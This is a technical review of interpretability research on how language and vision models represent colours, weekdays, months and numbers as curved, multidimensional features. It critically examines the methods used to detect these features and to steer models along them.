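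Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared this space with the activations that colour names produce in six models, five of them trained only on text. The names ranged from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night", and each came with the CIE-LAB coordinates of the colour that a person had given that name. For every layer, the researchers built one table of similarities between the activations, K, and another between the colours, L. After centring both tables, they computed

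alignment = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. It stayed between 0.0 and 0.2, usually peaking in the first few layers and falling by about 80 percent towards the output. Yet a linear probe on layer 6 of Mistral 7B classified the colour names as warm or cool with 96.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

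The two results are compatible because a probe needs only one direction that separates warm colours from cool ones. A model could place all the warm colours at one point and all the cool colours at another. The probe would then classify every colour correctly, although red would be no closer to orange than to yellow. A researcher who saw only the 96.7 percent might wrongly conclude that the model arranges colours as people do.

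However, a layer can contain the human arrangement and still have a low alignment score, because the score compares K as a whole. Suppose a layer contained an exact copy of a three-dimensional colour space, along with 100 unrelated directions of the same variance. With many colours, the simplest linear version of the score would be √(3/103), or 0.17, even though a researcher who knew the right three directions could recover the space perfectly. The low scores therefore show that most of the variation between colour names follows something other than perceived colour, but they don't rule out a small subspace that does follow it.

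The score also depends on the sample. In samples of only 122 English names, the peaks rose to between 0.20 and 0.26. Names that included a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached peaks of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for names without one, such as "dull teal". The models' arrangements of colours were much more consistent between languages, with scores of 0.56 to 0.71 before the first layer. Those comparisons covered only colours found in both languages, and small samples tend to raise the score, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Still, the contrast suggests that the models share a structure they learned from how people write about colour.

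Loyola and colleagues argue that alignment predicts how well a probe can read colours from a layer, but their results give only weak support for choosing a layer by its geometry. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment and warm–cool accuracy correlated at 0.70 across layers on one dataset. Of the 120 correlations they tested between measures of geometry and accuracy, however, only 12.5 percent were significant, when 5 percent would be expected by chance.

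### Hues in models that see

Models that process images have direct evidence of how colours look. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied three such models that also process text: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They made images of coloured shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel used in image-editing software. For each hue, they averaged the activations and subtracted the overall mean. The resulting vectors formed a ring, like the one for the days of the week.

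The ring of hues takes up more than two linear dimensions. If it were a flat circle, the cosine similarity of two hues would keep falling as they moved apart, until they were on opposite sides. In the models, it fell for roughly the first 90 degrees and later rose again in ripples. Such ripples require further waves on top of the basic circle, and each wave adds two linear dimensions, as it does in grid cells.

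The hues were also unevenly spaced around the ring. Those that people call "green" bunched together, which Savietto and colleagues interpret as a distortion towards the categories of language, though they leave open whether language causes it. All three models had nearly the same arrangement, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between them. But equal steps around the software's colour wheel don't look equally different to people, and many neighbouring greens are hard to tell apart, so some of the bunching could be perceptual. Repeating the comparison with distances in CIE-LAB would separate the two explanations.

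The spacing seems to matter for what the models do. In one task, a model had to pick which of 4 to 12 labelled squares was closest in colour to a target. Similarity between the hue vectors correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with the model's confidence, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel. The two measures predicted the answer about equally well, at 67 to 75 percent, so the answers alone gave little reason to prefer either geometry.

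Colour categories can likewise hide differences between image encoders. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven encoders with a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. In that model, a colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories, such as red and dark red. Grouping 330 standard colours by their activations matched the human categories about equally well in all eleven encoders. The encoders differed clearly, however, in how well they matched the graded overlaps between categories. After the researchers removed what ordinary colour distance could explain, the correlation with the human overlaps was about 0.46 for two encoders trained to fill in missing parts of images. It was at most 0.28 for the other nine, and close to zero for one of them that had learned from captions.

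## Searching for features that need more than one dimension

A ring of hues or weekdays takes at least two coordinates to describe, but so does any pair of unrelated features. For example, a language model might store a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. The two would fill a plane, but each would vary independently of the other. Researchers therefore need a way to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones.

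### Features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a point in d dimensions to each input in some set, such as every mention of a weekday. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates divides them into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

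- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude may come close to this.
- **Mixture:** on some share of the inputs, b stays at zero and only a varies, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest. Dog breeds could work this way, with one direction per breed and only one breed active at a time.

A feature that no rotation can split in either way is irreducible.

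Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. To test separability, they compute the mutual information between a and b (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) at 1,000 rotations of the plane and take the lowest value. To test for mixtures, they look for the thin straight band that holds the largest share of the points. The band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. An irreducible feature has high mutual information at every rotation and no such band that holds a large share of the points.

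The four corners of a square have zero mutual information when the axes run along its sides, so they are two yes-or-no features. For seven exact points on a ring of weekdays, the lowest mutual information for any choice of axes is 1.95 bits, and a band can cover at most two of the days (29 percent). Seven points scattered at random would score higher, at about 2.5 bits. The tests therefore detect that the coordinates depend on each other, but not that the points form a ring or any other smooth shape.

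### Clustering a dictionary of directions

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used SAEs. An SAE pays a penalty for every direction it activates. If its dictionary had only two directions for a ring, it would have to activate both for nearly every point. It does better with many directions that point at different parts of the ring, because it can then activate only a few at a time. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, which suggests a search:

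1. Group the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, skipping inputs on which none of its directions is active.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and look for irreducible shapes, by eye or with the two tests.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups. Three groups formed rings, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. The researchers had first spotted these rings by eye. When they combined the two tests to rank the groups, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected roughly 2,000 of 2,700 groups and found rings for days and months but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

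The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, and the rings widened as intensity rose, so the full shape was closer to a cone. In Mistral, "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

### Calendar arithmetic

To see whether models use these rings, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

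| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |

Guessing would get 7 and 12 answers right, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the rings. Finding a ring in a model is therefore not evidence that the model can use it to do arithmetic.

For the other two models, the researchers intervened on the activation at the day or month in the question. They reduced the activations to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map each day to its place on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's place on that circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a question about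 the other day. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

The probe itself is weak evidence for a ring. With only seven days, a linear map from five dimensions can fit almost any arrangement of points to a circle. For seven randomly placed points, it would account for five-sixths of the circle's variance on average. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) tests probes for days and months on examples left out of training, but notes that this leaves only six days of the week to fit.

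Engels and colleagues address this problem better by repeating the intervention in the plane that the SAE clustering had found without using the calendar task. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new day's answer scored on average 2.01 logits above the original answer, compared with 2.58 for the probe trained on the task. These gaps correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1. In layer 6, the SAE plane from layer 8 still gave a gap of 2.32 in favour of the new answer, whereas the task-trained probe from layer 8 had almost no effect.

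These experiments showed that a single plane can supply the day of the week to the calculation, and that a search without labels can find such planes. Engels and colleagues went further and called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Later work on a closely related model contradicts this claim for the addition step.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which also has the rings. If the model counted by rotating around the weekday ring, the ring should be present where the model combines the day with the number of days to add, which is at the last token, in the feedforward block of layer 18. But at that token, the researchers couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

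They found that layer 18 does ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months produced February. About 0.2 percent of the neurons in the block, 28 in total, do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent.

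The calculation still involves circles, but they have periods such as 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. The result therefore supports the claim that some features need more than one dimension, but it also shows that the model may not compute with the most visible ring. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only forward counting, so Mistral may work differently.

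### Why text produces rings

If the model doesn't compute with a ring, something else must produce it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the ring to how often words occur near each other. They build a matrix M by comparing how often each pair of words appears together with how often the pair would appear together by chance. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

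For months, the entry depends mainly on how far apart the two months are. January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves their part of the matrix unchanged, a property called translation symmetry. Let c_d be the entry for months that are d months apart, and suppose each month j has a value on a wave that completes k cycles per year, cos(30°kj). Multiplying the wave by the matrix adds up contributions from months before and after j, and these combine in pairs:

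c_d cos(30°k(j + d)) + c_d cos(30°k(j − d)) = 2c_d cos(30°kd) · cos(30°kj)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on j, so the wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

λ_k = c₀ + 2c₁cos(30°k) + 2c₂cos(60°k) + … + 2c₅cos(150°k) + c₆cos(180°k)

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Together, the sine and cosine for k = 1 place the twelve months evenly around a circle.

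Suppose the association halves with every month of separation, so c₀ to c₆ are 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to 1/64. The wave with k = 0 has the same value for every month, so subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining waves are as follows.

| Cycles per year | Directions | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 | 13% |
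| 4 | 2 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 4% |

A plot of the first two principal components would show a perfect circle but leave out more than half of the variance. The faster waves add ripples in other directions, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports such a ripple in the third principal component for months. The months span eleven linear dimensions, with a participation ratio of about 7.3, but a single number, the time of year, is enough to locate every point on the curve.

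Karkada and colleagues found that both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and language models' internal activations closely match the predicted shapes. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the theory correctly predicts an open, rippled curve.

The ring also remained in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary after they deleted the associations between months from the matrix. This is because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August, so the order of the months can still be recovered from these words. Adding a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the ring, but adding number words was not.

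The proofs apply to word embeddings, not to language models, which use context. "May", for example, has other meanings, and the models' ring of months became rounder from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. Still, the theory explains why even GPT-2 has rings that it can't use to count, since a model can learn them just from predicting which words occur together.

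### Covering a curve with straight directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only add directions together with nonnegative weights. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten directions on points from a circle, it spread the directions around the circle, as the clustering search assumes.

How accurately an SAE can reconstruct a circle depends heavily on how many directions can be active at once. If it has n evenly spaced directions and can use only one at a time, the worst error is sin(180°/n) times the radius. That is 31 percent of the radius with ten directions, and it takes 32 directions to get below 10 percent. If the SAE can use two neighbouring directions at a time, three directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

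Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of directions, no larger than the manifold's linear dimension, reconstructs all of it. It shatters the manifold if different directions reconstruct different parts, with almost no overlap. Dilution is the intermediate case, where many overlapping directions are active but no small group covers the whole manifold.

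An idealised SAE with low error provably captures a manifold of linear dimension k if its dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold and every two directions in the dictionary have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). A flat ring has k = 2, so the limit is 1/3. Seven directions spaced evenly around the ring break this condition, because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62.

To test the theory, they generated points in 128 dimensions from sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and trained SAEs with 512 directions. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four directions could be active at once. They shattered the shapes when fewer could be active and diluted them when more could.

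In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, none of five SAE designs achieved compact capture. The share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of directions reached the manifold's linear dimension. Among the directions for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. A researcher who inspected only one of these directions would see, for example, a detector for years ending in 7, but no sign that the years lie along a curve.

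Dilution also causes trouble for the clustering search. On a flat ring, the directions for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, so they can end up in the same group only through a chain of neighbours. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues cut links with a cosine below 0.5. Seven evenly spaced directions would stay connected, but five would fall apart, because their neighbours have a cosine of only 0.31. (A component that all the days share, such as the intensity direction, would raise these numbers.)

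Bhalla and colleagues therefore group directions by when they are active. They fit a statistical model that gives each pair of directions a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two directions belong to the same manifold. The couplings clearly separated colours, days and temperature, while cosine similarity did not, though this comparison used only three directions per concept. The method also found a manifold nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had found so few interpretable rings, but considered weak clustering as one possible explanation.

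### Activations as sums of points

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah argues that "linear" had come to mean two things. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition and become more intense when scaled up. Olah considers the second claim much more important, and a ring-shaped feature can satisfy it because each point on the ring can scale up and down along its own ray.

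Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, state a version of this idea as the weak linear representation hypothesis:

h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ

Each aⱼ is a positive amount of an ordinary concept direction cⱼ, and each pᵣ is a point on some other manifold, such as a ring. Only a few terms of either kind are active at once, and different terms are nearly perpendicular. Without the pᵣ terms, this is the usual hypothesis, in which every manifold is a ray from the origin. Bhalla and colleagues use almost the same model.

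Mackey and colleagues also propose a way to separate the two kinds of term without knowing any of the manifolds. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which the point can move and, to a first approximation, stay on the manifold. A point on a ray can move only along the ray, so the point's vector lies in the tangent space. On a ring centred on the origin, the tangent is perpendicular to the point's vector. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the rays and remove the rings.

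A test of this used a small network with 16-dimensional activations that did two tasks at once, addition modulo 53 and copying a list of eight numbers. The network used two circles to do the addition. Keeping only the tangent part of the activation preserved the copying but reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved the addition but ruined the copying.

The results for language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters were less uniform. For six sets of prompts, the researchers used a linear tool to estimate which words an activation makes more likely. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part alone gave readings at least as good as the full activation on all six. On arithmetic, however, OLMo 2 7B gave better readings from the remainder, and Llama 3.2 3B needed both parts. This suggests that most of the readable content is linear, with exceptions where curved features are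 likely. Because the tool is linear, though, it may miss curved content.

The method also has trouble with the rings that Engels and colleagues found. If a ring grows and shrinks with intensity, it sweeps out a cone. When the cone's tip is at the origin, every point on the cone lies in the tangent space at that point, so the projection would keep the feature and classify it as linear, even though it needs more than one dimension.

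### One ring or two linear features

Some researchers doubt that rings require a new kind of feature. A ring could be two ordinary linear features, a cosine and a sine, whose values depend on each other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the view that all features are one-dimensional and infers that it should be possible to rebuild any curved structure from them. For colours, it compares a map of 865 colour names with one based on eight of an SAE's 131,000 directions. Even a perfect match wouldn't decide the question, because an SAE that covers a real curve with straight directions would also rebuild it.

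Engels and colleagues' tests don't decide it either, since they measure only whether the coordinates depend on each other, and two separate features can be correlated. Nor does one of their most striking interventions. In Mistral, they moved the activation to points all over the plane, well inside and outside the ring, and found that the answer depended on the angle. This looks like evidence for a circular code, but two linear features predict the same thing. If a later layer scores each day d, at angle θ_d, by adding a multiple of each coordinate, the score is

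x cos θ_d + y sin θ_d = r cos(θ − θ_d)

where r and θ are the radius and angle of the point. The day nearest in angle gets the highest score whatever the radius.

A more informative experiment changes one coordinate at a time. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did this while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lay on a curve, but a single direction for each number controlled the answer. Where the model brings the two numbers together, changing the activation along both directions separately had nearly the same effect as replacing its position in the whole plane they span. So the model didn't use most of the curve for this task. Comparing numbers requires only their order, which one line can represent, so the result doesn't carry over to tasks where the values wrap around.

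For the weekday ring, a researcher could swap in another day's x alone, its y alone, and then both, and record how the scores of all seven answers change. If the score changes from the two single swaps add up to the change from the joint swap, the later layers treat x and y as linear features. If they don't, the later layers combine the coordinates in a way that can't be seen by changing either one alone. Engels and colleagues describe a similar criterion in an appendix, but they didn't adopt it as their main definition because it depends on a particular set of prompts.

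Repeating the swaps with rotated axes would show whether any pair of axes is special. For example, part of the network might respond only to a direction from midweek to weekend. If every rotation gave the same result, the network would depend on the plane, but there would be no reason to name any particular pair of axes in it.

Another test is whether the representation is continuous between the days, in which case Olah suggests that a multidimensional feature is the more natural description. Engels and colleagues found some support for continuity in layer 30 of Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Along a smooth curve fitted through the seven days, sensitivity was higher between the days than at them. This pattern, which repeated seven times, suggests separate states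 with nothing meaningful in between. The paper acknowledges that its curve-fitting method could contribute to the pattern.

The two findings may be compatible, because a model could place "very late on Monday" between the days by blending Monday with Tuesday, without representing time as continuous. An equal blend would lie midway along the straight line between the two days, at 90 percent of the ring's radius, while a point on a continuous circle would lie at the full radius. Measuring the radius could therefore distinguish the two, but it would take many examples because differences in intensity also change the radius. Weekdays are also a poor test of continuity, as *Spokes, not a Ring* points out, because there are only seven of them. Hues and temperatures would be a fairer test because they have real values between any two examples.

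## Steering with a line, a subspace or a curve

A fitted shape, such as the ring of weekdays, describes where a model's activations fall. A researcher can test that description with steering, by moving an activation to any point on the shape and seeing what the model writes. If a shape represents animals, steering to any point on it should produce text about animals, and steering to points across the whole shape should produce text covering the full range of animals.

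### When one direction is enough

The simplest shape is a line. For a concept with two values, the average activations μ₀ and μ₁ lie on one line, and adding v = μ₁ − μ₀ moves the first average onto the second. This single direction may still be unreliable, because individual examples scatter around their averages. A concept with seven values may need more than a line, because its averages can span up to six dimensions.

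Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 two-choice behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun ran 250 questions with each of the two answers filled in and averaged the differences between the paired activations. Adding this mean difference while the model answered 500 new questions shifted its preferences in the intended direction on average, but for about a third of the questions the preference moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

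Two measurements on the training examples predicted how well a behaviour would respond. One was the average cosine between v and each example's own difference. The other was how far apart the two sets of activations lay along v:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean positions of the two sets on the line, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations. When either measurement was higher, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer questions in the wrong direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation predict steering success across several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

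Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour's representation is too nonlinear for one direction to approximate. That is possible, but a low cosine could also mean that the examples differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Disagreement between examples also shortens v. If every difference has length 1 and the average cosine with v is 0.5, then v has length 0.5, so adding it moves the activation half as far as it would if the examples agreed completely. Some of the weaker effects may therefore be due to a shorter v.

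Trained linear classifiers separated the two answers with little or no overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This separation is not evidence of a better direction, because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations used for training. In 4,096 dimensions, almost any 1,000 points can be split perfectly into two groups along some direction, however they are labelled.

Braun also built the steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Some of these vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet on average they steered about equally well. So a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only one that does.

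One direction is a reasonable choice if the concept has two values, the differences between examples mostly point along v, and the two sets of examples hardly overlap along v. One direction can also be enough for a concept with many values if the task depends only on their order, as when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared two-digit numbers.

### Sampling from a proposed shape

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for concepts with many values, covering animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each item, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers removed the name and recorded the activation just before where it had been, at one layer in each of four models: Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B. They made ten versions of each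 dataset, leaving out different items or whole categories, such as reptiles.

They compared ten methods. Two of them find a single direction, either by subtracting means or by training the direction for detection and steering together (ReFT-r1). Five find an affine subspace, a flat region such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin. Any point in it has the form

s = Lz + b

where L holds k perpendicular directions, z holds the k coordinates, and the offset b is the concept's average activation. These five methods choose L by PCA, factor analysis, a linear probe, a probe that favours few dimensions, or the differences between the items' averages. Of the other three methods, one uses SAE directions and another uses one cluster from a mixture of 9,000 Gaussian clouds fitted to general text. The last fits a curve through the averages, which requires values with a known order.

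The test is the same for every shape:

1. Draw random points from the shape. For a subspace, the coordinates z come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Its spread σ is set so that as many points as possible have the length of a real activation.
2. While the model answers an unrelated request, replace its activation h with (1 − α)h + αs. The strength α fades as the answer goes on.
3. Have another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, rate each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, for fluency and for following the request.
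4. Collect all the items mentioned and score their diversity from 0 to 2.

The diversity score adds two entropies, one for individual items and one for categories. Each is divided by its maximum, or by an estimate of the maximum when nobody can list every item:

D = −Σ p log p / log Z

Here p is an item's or category's share of all mentions, and Z is the number of possibilities. If every answer mentioned only dogs, both entropies would be zero. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply.

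The researchers tested most methods with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. The table gives each method's overall score, averaged over the concepts, using that method's best k for each concept. The table omits the curve because the researchers tested it mainly on the concept of weekdays.

| Method | Gemma 1B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine methods | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
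| Gaussian cluster | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE directions | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random points around the centre | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

For the prompting row, the researchers told the model to work the concept into its answer and gave it three worked examples, without changing its activations. The smallest model often failed to do this, but in the other three, prompting beat every form of steering. In those three models, though, the affine methods spread mentions more evenly than prompting did over categories such as mammals and birds.

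The affine methods also produced items that were not in their training examples. In Gemma 3 1B, factor analysis averaged 72 mentions of new animals in 150 answers, compared with 41 for the difference in means.

### The centre and the number of dimensions

The affine methods beat both single-direction methods in all four models, and Appapogu and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts with many values need more than one direction. But the affine methods' scores changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions. At k = 1, an affine subspace is also a line, but it passes through the concept's average activation, while the lines used by the single-direction methods pass through the origin.

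That difference puts the single directions at a large disadvantage. Because z is centred on zero, half of their samples point away from the concept. When the researchers removed the offset from the multidimensional methods as well, the scores fell in every model. They conclude that much of the affine advantage comes from the offset.

The separate ratings support this explanation. In Gemma 3 1B, the difference in means scored nearly as high for diversity as the affine method built from differences between averages (1.42 against 1.53), but much lower for mentioning the concept at all (0.63 against 1.64). The other three models also show a small gap in diversity and a larger one in mentions. If a single direction failed because it had too few dimensions, the model should mention the concept but cover little of its range.

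However, the centre alone is not enough. Random points scattered around it in all directions scored 1.39 in Gemma 3 1B but no more than 0.63 in the other models. This suggests that the directions matter too, but the comparison is confounded because scattering points in every direction of a large space disturbs much more than the concept. In Qwen, the fluency rating fell to 0.27. A fairer test would sample from random subspaces of 1 to 16 dimensions through the same centre.

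The flat scores don't prove that one dimension is enough, either. The procedure keeps samples at realistic lengths, so adding dimensions leaves less movement along each one. At a fixed distance from the centre, typical movement along any one direction is a quarter as large at k = 16 as at k = 1. A gain from the new directions could therefore offset a loss from moving less along the old ones, leaving the score flat. The sampling also uses the same spread in every direction, although real activations vary more along some directions than others.

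Choosing the best k after seeing the test scores favours methods with several values of k over the single directions, which have only one. This bias is probably small next to a gap of half a point. For weekdays, the affine scores usually varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between versions of the dataset. The bias does matter for ranking the five affine methods, whose scores differ by at most 0.1 in any model.

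The small number of prompts is a greater concern. Each test used five requests with 30 samples each, and every version of the dataset used the same five requests, so the reported variation doesn't show how the scores would change with other requests. The researchers also acknowledge that AI judges don't always agree with people.

As a control, they fitted the same shapes to unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain" and "bus". In Gemma 3 1B and Llama, the nouns scored low and their scores improved with more dimensions, as expected of words that share no concept. But in Gemma 3 27B, and for some methods in Qwen, some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns. Either those concepts have a different shape, or the methods failed to find the right subspace.

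### A curve through the days of the week

For weekdays, the researchers could also sample from a closed curve through the seven averages. The table gives the scores for the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Five affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
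| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The complete curve had the highest weekday score in only one of the three larger models, Gemma 3 27B, although Appapogu and colleagues describe it as the best method overall for weekdays. Its average over those three models was 1.79, the same as for factor analysis and slightly below prompting. The complete curve also used every day, while the affine methods had to work with some days missing. When the curve had days missing too, it tied with the best affine method in one model and scored below all five in the other two.

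The benchmark isn't well suited to detecting the benefits of a curve, because an answer gets full marks for mentioning any day. It doesn't test whether steering to the point for Tuesday produces "Tuesday", or whether steering slightly farther along the curve produces "Wednesday".

### Straight and curved paths between two values

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the points in between. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or straight across:

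h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

The straight and curved paths both start at h₀ and end at h₁, so they differ only in between. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On straight paths, probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of these paths, the combined probability of unrelated words sometimes exceeded that of any single answer.

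To measure how unnatural the outputs became, the researchers fitted a second curve, this time through the model's normal output probabilities. At each step they computed the distance from the steered probabilities p to the nearest point q on this curve:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

For weekdays, the outputs' average distance from normal along the path was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 on the curve and 13.49 on the line. Across the four tasks, the outputs were about 2.8 times as far from normal on the line as on the curve.

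The jumps can occur even if the later layers read the ring linearly. On the flat ring of weekdays, the straight path from Monday to Thursday comes within 22 percent of the radius of the centre. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day in angle for only 29 percent of the straight path, compared with 67 percent of the path around the ring. Along that part of the straight path, the point is never more than 36 percent of the radius from the centre, so a linear readout gives all seven days similar scores and anything else in the activation can change the answer.

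Part of the curve's advantage also comes from how it is constructed, because it passes through the average activations for the days in between. A chain of straight segments from each day to the next would be a useful control. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from passing through the days in order, and the exact curvature would matter little.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural sequence. This search gives more independent evidence because it didn't require the activations to lie on the fitted curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

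These interventions were at layer 28, after the layers where Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds the numbers. The results therefore concern how the model represents its answer and don't show that it counts by moving around a ring.

The same approach works with two coordinates. The researchers placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through them. The model learned from the walk which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predicted word horizontally on the grid and left its vertical position almost unchanged, while straight paths again produced jumps.

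All these tasks have a known order or layout, and the answer is the concept itself. Wurgaft and colleagues haven't tested abstract concepts such as persuasion, which have no agreed order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order, though it too uses arithmetic tasks for testing.

### Changing a mean without changing the spread

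Steering along a straight line can also change something the researcher meant to leave alone, as happens with overlapping semantic axes. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and standard deviation, so the researchers could check both after every intervention.

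With the standard deviation fixed at 100, activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. To move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500, the researchers added part of the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions were much more spread out than they should have been. An equal mixture of the predictions for 300 and 700 would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be 224. A researcher who checked only the mean would have missed this side effect. Moving along the fitted curve changed the mean and kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

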